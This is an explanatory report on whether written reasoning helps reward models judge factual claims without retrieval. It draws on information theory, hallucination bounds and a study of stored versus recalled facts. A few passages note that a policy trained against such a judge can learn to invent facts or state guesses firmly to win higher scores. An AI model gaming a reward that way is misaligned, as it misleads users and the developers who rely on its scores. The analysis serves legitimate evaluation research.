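# Can reasoning help a reward model judge facts it cannot look up?

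## How a reward model judges facts without looking them up

A reward model scores the answers of another model, called the policy, which is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Developers use reward models because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key that a program could check against. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a reward model can pick the best of several answers, filter machine-written examples before they enter a training set, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Reinforcement learning can make the policy repeat mistakes that the reward model misses. If invented dates score as well as real ones, for example, training does nothing to stop the policy from inventing them.

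Many reward models now write out reasoning before they give a score. This helps a good deal in mathematics, but it is much less clear whether it helps a model judge plain facts using only what it learned in training, without a search engine or answer sheet. The effect may also depend on whether the model never learned the fact, learned it but has trouble recalling it, or recalls it easily.

### From an answer to a number

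A scalar reward model outputs a number directly. Developers typically build one by taking a language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting in its place a layer with a single output. The training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark from a person or a program on the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns two scores into the probability that answer A is the preferred one:

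P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices in the data. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so a lead of 2 points gives about 88% whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 10 and 8. The formula has no term for truth, so the model learns to mark down false statements only to the extent that whoever labelled the pairs noticed them and marked them down. If the training answers are labelled "correct" or "incorrect" instead, developers can train the model as a classifier, which outputs an estimated probability that the answer is right.

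A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, show how such text becomes a number. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and an instruction to verify step by step. The model then writes a chain of thought, meaning the text that comes before its verdict. After that comes a fixed question: is the answer correct, yes or no? At every position a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the score is simply the probability of "Yes" at that point. Another run would produce a different chain of thought and perhaps a different probability. The researchers therefore sample K chains, 32 in most of their experiments, and take the mean:

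score = (1/K) × the sum over all K chains of P("Yes" | question, answer, chain)

In one of their examples, a school math problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of two other services, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The bundle costs $16, so Tim saves $34. The proposed solution takes $10 as the price of both services together, which gives a bundle price of $8 and a saving of $42. A scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model recomputed the bundle price in its chain of thought, found the mismatch and gave an averaged score of 0.0015.

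Other designs vary the last step. When the model compares two answers, the score can be the log-probability of the token that names the winner, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. Some hybrids write a critique and then pass it to a numerical output layer. *RM-R1* (2025) puts models that reason before the verdict in a separate category, but this report counts them as generative. The labels "with thinking" and "without thinking" indicate whether the model writes a chain of thought before the verdict. A judge is any language model asked to assess an answer, including every generative reward model.

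### What the judge has to go on

In the streaming problem, the question contains every number needed to check the answer. Factual answers rarely come with the information needed to check them, so the judge has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can produce from its trained weights alone.

The natural unit for a factual check is smaller than an answer and often smaller than a sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies and split them into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "She was a Polish chemist born in 1867" contains at least three: a nationality, a profession and a year. The more general term is atomic claim, since a claim may be false. In 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for the study, some facts were supported and others were not, so a single verdict on the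 whole sentence would be wrong about some of them.

Min and colleagues then ran the same judge in two ways. In one, the prompt held only the atomic claim and the words "True or False?". In the other, a retrieval system first fetched passages from Wikipedia and put them in front of the claim. The first is ungrounded judgment, which means giving a verdict without search, documents or a reference answer. A judge that has at least one of these is grounded. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also uses a grounded judge, a generative verifier that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, which is much easier than knowing the answer. *Generative Verifiers* uses grounding to prepare its school mathematics data, where a model saw a reference solution while it wrote the training rationales (written reasons for a verdict), but the finished verifier is ungrounded because it works without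 one.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write that judging without references works poorly in domains where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. An example from Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, illustrates this problem. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, the policy answered 1958, but the reference answer is 1957.

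Suppose an ungrounded judge receives the question of when Toyota arrived in America and the wrong answer "1958", with no reference. Without thinking, it relies on whatever association its weights hold between Toyota, America and the late 1950s. "1958" fits that association well, so the probability of "Yes" might be 0.7 (an invented figure), and the answer passes. With thinking, the judge might first write that Toyota was exporting cars by the late 1950s, that it opened an American business around then, and that the year was 1957 or 1958. If training left a firm link between the arrival and 1957, writing about the surrounding events may help the judge retrieve the correct year and change its verdict. If there is no such link, the extra sentences come from the same weights as the bare verdict, and the judge still has nothing to check "1958" against.

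### Why a birthplace is unlike a calculation

Written reasoning might help a reward model judge facts because it helps with other judging tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges with thinking did clearly better on average, by nearly nine points on a multilingual benchmark. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same Qwen3 models as judges with and without thinking and found the largest gains in mathematics and coding, with small or even negative gains on knowledge questions.

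Three of their cases show the difference. The first problem asked how many times the factor 7 occurs in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, the judge preferred the wrong solution because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking, it did the count itself (seven multiples of 7, plus one more for 49, makes eight) and picked the right one. The second case asked why Mars is red, and one answer gave iron oxide as the cause while the other gave copper oxide. The judge was right in both modes because it recalled the fact immediately, and longer reasoning added nothing. The third was a medical multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose the correct answer without thinking, but with thinking it reasoned its way to a different option and marked the correct answer down.

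These excerpts are hand-picked and prove little about how often this happens, but they do show what the written steps are for. When a calculation goes wrong at a particular line, the judge can redo that line using only the rules of arithmetic, which it uses in thousands of other problems. But if an answer says that some minor chemist was born in Lyon, no rule leads from the chemist's name to the town. The judge can write three paragraphs about the birthplace and still not have checked it the way it checked the sevens.

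Many factual answers mix recall with a step or two of inference, so questions can't be sorted by subject into those that need recall and those that need reasoning. For example, a reward model that has a woman's birth date and the date she won a prize can check "She was 34 when she won the prize" by subtraction. A gain on "factual questions" may therefore come from the inference.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the judge without thinking still had to give a short explanation before its verdict, and the instructions for the two judges differed essentially only in the word "short". The paper therefore compares a few sentences of explanation with a long deliberation. Comparing long deliberation with a scalar model, or with a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No", would give a starker contrast.

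### Whose chain of thought?

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together two experiments. In one, the judge writes its own chain of thought and then gives a verdict. In the other, the judge reads a chain of thought that the policy wrote on the way to its answer. Tu and colleagues studied the reading case. With q for the question, a for the answer and r for the policy's reasoning, they compare

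J(q, a) with J(q, a, r)

where J is the judge's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Their judges wrote no reasoning of their own, a restriction the researchers put down to computing costs. Nothing in their results therefore says directly whether a judge does better when it thinks. The labels invite the mistake: their tables mark the two conditions "w/o Think" and "w/ Think", and the thinking in question is the policy's. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, by contrast, the reasoning mode belongs to the judge.

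In the Toyota case, the policy's reasoning mentioned exports in the 1950s, dated the first sale to 1958, noted that some sources might give 1957 for the initial import, and then settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted year. A judge that reads this reasoning sees the correct year, 1957, which it might never have produced from its own weights, but it also sees an argument for rejecting that year. It would have neither if it had only the answer and its own chain of thought.

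The policy is the model that learns from the scores, so its reasoning can drift towards whatever the judge accepts. The policy's reward doesn't put this pressure on the judge's own reasoning. The distinction is less clear when a model grades an answer it has just written, because its earlier reasoning is still in the context. Otherwise, it is useful to know which model wrote the reasoning behind any result. "With thinking" here always means that the judge wrote its own reasoning.

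### Two ways to be wrong

A judge that passes or fails single answers can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of false answers that it passes as correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, blends the two in proportions that depend on the test set. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

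accuracy = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

In one of the test sets that Tu and colleagues used, only 23.2% of the policy's answers were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would be 76.8% accurate on that set, with a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%.

Milder versions of the same thing are harder to spot. A judge that ignores the answers and rejects half of them at random scores 50%. If it rejects nine in ten at random, its accuracy on this set rises to 71.4%, even though it is no better at telling true answers from false ones. So when a judge does better with thinking than without it on a set of mostly false answers, accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning uncovered errors or long deliberation only made the judge more inclined to reject answers.

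Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does better. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's success rate on correct answers and its success rate on false ones, which works out as

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2

Both random judges score 50% on balanced accuracy, as does the one that rejects everything. In an example from the paper, 200 of 1,000 items belong to the class the judge is supposed to find, which here can be treated as the correct answers. One judge passes 50 of these and wrongly passes 20 of the others. A stricter judge passes 40 and makes no false acceptances. The stricter judge has higher accuracy, 84% to 83%, but lower balanced accuracy, 60% to 61%. The differences are small, and a developer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances might reasonably prefer the stricter judge. Balanced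 accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which suits Collot and colleagues' purpose of comparing how often different models show some behaviour. Training a policy may call for other weights, which is a reason to report both rates and leave the weighting to the reader.

A judge's estimate of the overall share of supported claims can mislead even more than its accuracy does. Min and colleagues measured how far such estimates were from the human figure, which was 42.5% for one model's claims. Random guessing gives an estimate of 50%, which is off by only 7.5 points. An ungrounded judge built on a small Llama model was off by 7.1.

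The denominators of published error rates also need checking. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as a share of incorrect answers, but their reported figures and accuracy add up to 100%, so the figures must be shares of all answers. On the set where 76.8% of answers are false, the reported 38.2% therefore corresponds to a false acceptance rate of about 50%.

A judge's strictness doesn't affect its result when a test uses only the order of its scores. If a judge has to choose between one correct and one false answer, it can't gain by rejecting more, and guessing is right 50% of the time. With one correct answer among four, as in most of *RewardBench 2*, guessing is right 25% of the time. For single claims, the corresponding measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one, which is again 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold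 at which "probably true" becomes "pass" trades one error rate against the other but doesn't change ROC-AUC.

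## The argument that reasoning cannot supply missing knowledge

If a judge never learned a fact, it seems that it can only guess whether a claim about that fact is true, and a short argument suggests that no amount of thinking will change this:

1. An ungrounded judge computes its chain of thought from its trained weights, the prompt and the random draws that pick each token.
2. The weights stopped changing when training ended, and the prompt holds only a question, a proposed answer and some instructions.
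3. The random draws have nothing to do with whether the answer is true.
4. Anything the chain of thought reveals about the answer's truth was therefore in the weights or the prompt already, and the same goes for the verdict that follows it.

The argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem for this, the data processing inequality: processing data cannot increase the information that the data carry about something else. For a judge it reads

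I(T; V | x, y) ≤ I(T; W | x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the proposed answer, T is whether the answer is true, V is the verdict and W is the judge's weights. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The bar means "given that x and y are already known". A claim that is equally likely to be true or false leaves one bit of uncertainty. A judge that is always right removes the whole bit, one that is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike, removes about 0.28 bits, and a coin toss removes none.

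The weights are treated as uncertain, even though the developer has them in a file, because the probabilities cover the ways things might have gone. The minor chemist, for example, might have come from Lyon or from Dijon. If the training text mentioned the town, a different birthplace would have led to slightly different weights, so the weights carry information about the birthplace. If no page mentioned the town or anything connected with it, the weights would have been the same either way, and the right-hand side is zero.

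The proof is short. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, gets there by splitting the same total in two ways. With C for the chain of thought, and everything still conditional on x and y:

I(T; W, C) = I(T; W) + I(T; C | W) = I(T; W) + 0

I(T; W, C) = I(T; C) + I(T; W | C) ≥ I(T; C)

The zero in the first line follows from the premises. Once the weights are known, the chain adds only random sampling, which is independent of T. The second line holds because mutual information is never negative. Together, the two lines give I(T; C) ≤ I(T; W). The same steps apply to the verdict and to the average over 32 sampled chains, which is less noisy than a single chain but draws on the same weights.

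*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) derives a result of this kind for models that diagnose pupils' mistakes in algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have squared the 2 and put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If a model sees only the problem and the answer, its chain of thought adds no information about which mistake the pupil made. A second problem can provide that information, because on (−3)² the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6. A search result would likewise provide missing information to a reward model judging a fact. However, the reward model may well have the disputed fact in its weights already, whereas the diagnosing model has nothing in its weights about this particular pupil.

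Long reasoning can also lose information. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a model receives outside evidence once and then reasons for several rounds, each based on the previous round's output. Unless the model rereads the evidence, its information about that evidence can only stay the same or shrink. This matters less for facts stored in a judge's weights, because the judge uses its weights to compute every token.

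### Facts newer than the training data

The clearest case is an arbitrary fact that arose after training, such as the birthday of a child born a year after the judge's newest training data. The judge's weights cannot depend on that date. Suppose that, after any amount of reasoning, the judge would accept m of the 365 possible dates. If every date is equally likely, it accepts the true date with probability m/365 and a randomly chosen wrong date with the same probability. Its balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC are therefore both 50%. Reasoning may change m, making the judge more lenient or more strict, but it cannot make the two acceptance rates differ.

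The argument applies only to arbitrary facts. A judge can check the date of an eclipse that took place after its training, because astronomers publish eclipse dates decades ahead. Facts that change are harder to judge. If a minister has left office since the judge's training, its weights still encode the old name, and it may accept the outdated answer and reject the correct one, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning could help a little, for instance if the judge recalls that an election was due and becomes less certain, but it still can't confirm the successor's name unless the training text hinted at it.

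### The Is-It-Valid problem

Many missing facts are old ones that the training text never mentioned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

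The researchers connect such inventions to a classification test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take the test without further training: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/N_false, where N_false is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result, with the symbols slightly renamed, is

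err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − N_valid/N_false − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood. On the right, err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies, and N_valid is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, tends to keep δ small.

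A single unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no idea of the date misclassifies half the items, so if δ is zero, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Guessing a date at random gives the same error rate.

The inequality assumes error-free training text and applies to the model immediately after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. It also notes that some questions cannot be answered, regardless of the model's size or its search and reasoning abilities.

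For reward models, the result suggests that the policy and the judge will often fail together. If both learned from similar text, the policy will invent the birthdays that the text left out, and the judge will be unable to tell that they are invented. The inequality implies that a model that classifies poorly will generate many errors, but it doesn't rule out a model that generates many errors and still classifies well. The test also uses random falsehoods, whereas a policy mostly produces falsehoods to which it assigns a high probability, and a judge with similar training may do the same.

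How many facts are missing in this way? Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the facts that appear exactly once. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, where chance picks each correct answer independently of the others. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m_false − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples, and m_false is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So if 20% of the birthdays in a very large training set appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and answers of "I don't know".

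The theorem uses facts seen once to estimate how many facts were never seen, with an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If many species on a birdwatcher's list were seen only once, there are probably many more that the birdwatcher has not seen at all. The theorem doesn't assume that models forget what they read only once. Its proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also covers a model that memorises every answer it has seen even once. That model's error rate is still close to sr, because it has to guess the answers it hasn't seen. The main step of the proof treats these unseen birthdays in the same way as the younger child's. The trained model doesn't depend on them, so they can be treated as if they were picked at random after training, and the expected classification error on them is then one half.

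Repeating a fact in the training text does not guarantee that a model will retain it either. In the same paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models are notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to each stage between a model's input and its output. The general principle that information lost at one stage cannot be recovered at a later one without a new source also applies to training.

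Even when the fact is missing, reasoning may help the judge recognise that it doesn't know the birthday, so that the probability of "Yes" moves from an unfounded 0.9 to something near the base rate. The inequality allows this because recognising the gap takes information about the weights, not about the birthday. Xu and Yu make the related point that their result does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. A judge that reports its uncertainty does less damage in training than one that guesses confidently, but it still can't separate true from false among the claims it can't check.

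### Refuting a claim without knowing the fact

A judge can sometimes catch an error about a person it has no information about. Suppose an answer includes the claim that an obscure physicist won a Nobel Prize in 1899. The first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901, so the claim is false whoever the physicist was. Reasoning may well help here, because the judge has to compare the two dates and might miss the conflict if it gave only a verdict.

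The inequality still holds here, because the weights already contained the date of the first prizes. The argument goes wrong when it infers that the weights hold no information about a claim because the judge never learned the fact. Weaker evidence can also help. For example, a French surname makes Lyon a more likely birthplace than Lima. The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that there are no such patterns, but few real facts are as random as birthdays.

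But deduction is better at refuting claims than at confirming them. It can rule out 1899, but it can rarely distinguish 1911 from 1912. A wrong claim may give the judge no contradiction to find, as when a policy gives 1958 instead of 1957 in the Toyota example. So this objection is a good reason to expect fewer false acceptances of absurd claims, but it gives little reason to expect the same for near misses.

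### Clues in the wording

The text of an answer can also reveal that it was a guess. Suppose half the answers about recent events come from a policy with a search engine and half from a policy that guesses, and the guessed answers tend to hedge or give conflicting dates. A judge that has learned these signs will have an accuracy above 50% even if it has no information about the events.

The inequality above hides this source of information because it holds the answer fixed. If Y stands for the answer before anyone knows what the policy will write, the full limit is

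I(T; V | x) ≤ I(T; Y | x) + I(T; W | x, Y)

The first term on the right is what the answer reveals by itself, and the second is what the weights add. The first term can be well above zero even for a fact newer than the training data, so a judge that doesn't know the fact isn't necessarily guessing. The premises allow for this because they count the prompt as a source.

Little of this favours reasoning in particular. Reasoning may help a judge compare an answer's first paragraph with its fourth, but a scalar reward model can also learn to penalise hedging. The clues are also likely to become less useful once training starts. If hedged answers score badly, the policy can learn to state its guesses firmly, which raises its scores without correcting the facts. To test whether a judge can check a fact, experimenters should therefore use pairs of answers that differ only in the disputed date or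 name.

### Knowledge that is out of reach without thinking

The most important objection for reward models is that a fact can be in the weights without affecting a quick verdict. The data processing inequality does not account for how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the coded messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, since unlimited computing power could decode them. Someone with ordinary computing power learns a great deal from the decoded messages but almost nothing from the coded ones.

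Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much a piece of data improves the best prediction available from a given family of predictors. If the family has no limits, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If the family is limited, for example to programs that can read plain English but cannot break codes, decoding the messages creates usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise argues that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

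Kalai and colleagues give an example of the same thing in language models. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. The word was in the prompt, but the models read it in chunks such as "EEP", which makes single letters hard to get at until something spells them out. DeepSeek-V3 also made up three birthdays, and spelling things out would not have produced the right one if it was missing from the weights.

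Writing can help partly because of how most language models are built. They are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a longer input adds parallel computation but no more layers, so a single pass can do only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. A chain of thought avoids this limit because each token becomes input for the next pass. When the researchers removed the chain, models' performance fell to a baseline on problems that needed more steps than a single pass could do.

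Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model can improve by training on its own outputs, given that it cannot create information it doesn't have. They argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, so the gain is computational rather than statistical. In one test, they sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step, although the model had received no new information.

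These results come mostly from reasoning tasks, and thinking might help much less with recalling a birthplace. The inequality can't settle whether it does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can improve access to information but can't add to what the inputs contain. The argument holds for a fact that is absent from the weights and that nothing else bears on. Only experiments can show how far a verdict given without thinking falls short of what the weights would allow for a stored fact, and how much of that gap thinking closes.

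### What this means for a judge's accuracy

A test set usually mixes stored facts with missing ones, so the effect of thinking depends on the mixture. A simple model makes this concrete:

accuracy = k × r + (1 − k) × [q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)]

Here k is the share of claims whose facts the judge has stored, and r is its accuracy on those claims. q is the share of claims that are true, assumed for simplicity to be the same for stored and missing facts. When the fact is missing, the judge accepts the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The bracket is the judge's accuracy on claims whose facts are missing.

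All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that 40% of the claims are true and that thinking has two effects. It raises r from 0.7 to 0.9, because the judge recalls more of what it has stored, and it raises a from 0.5 to 0.8, because a fluent rationale makes unfamiliar claims look plausible. Accuracy on missing facts then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The table gives the overall results for judges that have stored 60% and 20% of the facts. The error rates assume that r is the same for true and false claims.

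| Facts stored | Mode | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | without thinking | 62.0% | 38% | 38% |
| 60% | with thinking | 71.6% | 38% | 14% |
| 20% | without thinking | 54.0% | 46% | 46% |
| 20% | with thinking | 53.2% | 66% | 18% |

With these numbers, thinking improves accuracy once the judge has stored more than about 23% of the facts. At 60%, accuracy rises by almost ten points, but the judge passes exactly as many false claims as before, so it would accept a policy's invented dates just as often. At 20%, accuracy hardly moves while the false acceptance rate climbs by 20 points.

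The share of true claims matters as well. The change in accuracy that comes from thinking is

k × (change in r) + (1 − k) × (2q − 1) × (change in a)

and the second part has nothing to do with knowledge. It is negative here because most of the claims are false. If 60% of them were true instead, the judge with 20% of the facts would go from 54% to 62.8%. Of that gain of 8.8 points, 4 would come from better recall and 4.8 from saying "Yes" more often on a test where "Yes" is usually right.

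Deduction and clues in the wording can help a judge accept true claims about missing facts more often than false ones, so the formula would need a separate acceptance rate for each kind of claim in place of the single rate a. Better access to stored facts is reflected in r. To tell these effects apart, an experiment would first have to establish which facts the judge has stored.

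## Which facts a model has stored and which it can recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 13 language models that separates two explanations for a wrong answer. The fact may be missing from the model's weights (an empty shelf), or the model may have stored it but be unable to recall it when asked (a lost key). On facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models had very few empty shelves and many lost keys. Thinking recovered roughly half of the lost keys but helped little with the empty shelves.

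The models in this experiment answered questions and did not judge anyone else's answers. Even so, the experiment gives the best available estimate of how many facts a judge might have stored in its weights and how many of those thinking could help it recall.

### Telling a stored fact from a missing one

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so Calderon and colleagues define storage by a model's behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one in its training text. It recalls an encoded fact if it can also produce the fact when asked in a different way.

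One example is the Scottish band Love and Money. According to its Wikipedia article, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed the group with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the first encoding test, the model receives the article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue the text. In the second, it receives the same passage and a question asking for the bassist's name. The model takes both tests without thinking, because reasoning might let it work out a name that it hasn't stored.

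The recall tests leave out the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in more casual language. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against Wikipedia. A question's grade is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right. A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

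These unequal requirements create some of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six tests would be counted as encoding 96% of the facts but knowing only 41%. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but "fails to recall" can still mean failing just one of the four questions. The comparison between thinking and not thinking is more reliable because both modes are tested on the same four questions.

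The benchmark, WikiProfile, tests each of 2,150 facts with ten questions, the six above plus a multiple-choice version of each recall question. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to remove questions with more than one defensible answer. The researchers then inspected 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

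### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model from Google.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
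| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro has stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 has stored 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts even though it has stored them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares drop to 11% and 12%. Thinking therefore recovers 58% of the stored facts that Gemini 3 Pro otherwise fails to recall, and 64% of those for GPT-5. Across the seven models that developers had trained to think, thinking recovers about 40–65% of such facts.

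Thinking sometimes produces the right answer for facts that a model has not encoded. The paper puts the share at 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, and its detailed results work out to about 4–19%, which fits the second range better. The figures for the strongest models rest on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking produced the right answers for about six of them. The estimate for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, is firmer, at about 68 of 363 facts, or 19%. The models may have inferred some of these answers from other facts, and may have stored others that both encoding tests missed.

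Thinking can also make a model get a fact wrong that it would otherwise get right. The profiles don't show this, because a fact that a model knows without thinking counts as direct recall even if the model gets it wrong with thinking. Adding up the profiles therefore slightly overstates how well a model does when it always thinks.

The other six models, from the GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 families, have no special training in thinking, so the researchers told them to reason step by step. This recovered about a third of the lost keys for GPT-4.1, a fifth for Gemma 3 27B and a ninth for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma models became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right nearly every time. The models also differ in size and training data, so the contrast doesn't prove that training in thinking makes the difference. Even so, the contrast makes it risky to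 assume that a small judge will recall much more just because it is prompted to reason.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But the larger model has far more stored facts that it could fail to recall. The share of stored facts that the model recalls directly rises from 6% to 47%, so size seems to help with both storage and recall.

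### Asking the question backwards

The direction of a question strongly affects whether a model can recall a fact it has stored. Without thinking, GPT-5 can answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it has encoded, but reverse questions for only 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse, where a model that learned "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. Thinking adds 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which shrinks the gap from 9 points to 2. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no statistically significant difference in any of 104 tests.

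Models that show the reversal curse evidently still store the link from Paterson to the band Love and Money, but they often can't recall the band's name from the question alone. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick Love and Money from a list that also includes Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Without thinking, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones in this format, and the other four did about equally well on both. A possible explanation for the curse is that models learn the link in one direction only, but then they should have struggled with reverse questions here too. A judge also sees a proposed answer, although it usually lacks a list of alternatives to compare.

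### Well-known and obscure facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. The difference in recall is much larger. Without thinking, the model recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it has encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raises recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones.

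It may seem odd that thinking helps most with rare facts if it can't supply missing ones, since rare facts are the ones most likely to be missing. The percentages are easier to follow as counts for 1,000 popular and 1,000 rare facts:

| What happens to the fact | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled without thinking | 842 | 598 |
| Recalled only with thinking | 112 | 190 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 41 | 157 |
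| Not encoded | 5 | 55 |

Thinking recovers more rare facts than popular ones because the model has stored more rare facts that it can't recall without thinking. There are 347 of these rare facts, compared with 153 popular ones. Thinking recovers about 55% of the rare ones and 73% of the popular ones, so a given fact in this group is less likely to be recovered if it is rare. The last row accounts for almost none of the gain for either rare or popular facts.

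The pattern holds only if the model has stored most of the rare facts. The smaller Gemma models have a much wider gap between the shares of popular and rare facts they store, and thinking doesn't narrow the gap in recall. A developer who builds a reward model on a small language model can't count on the gains that Gemini 3 Pro shows.

Earlier researchers took errors about obscure subjects as a sign of missing knowledge. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and a version of GPT-3 answered 19%. Larger models did clearly better only on popular subjects. The researchers concluded that models memorise little of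 the long tail, meaning facts about subjects that few pages mention or few people look up, and that making models larger would not help much.

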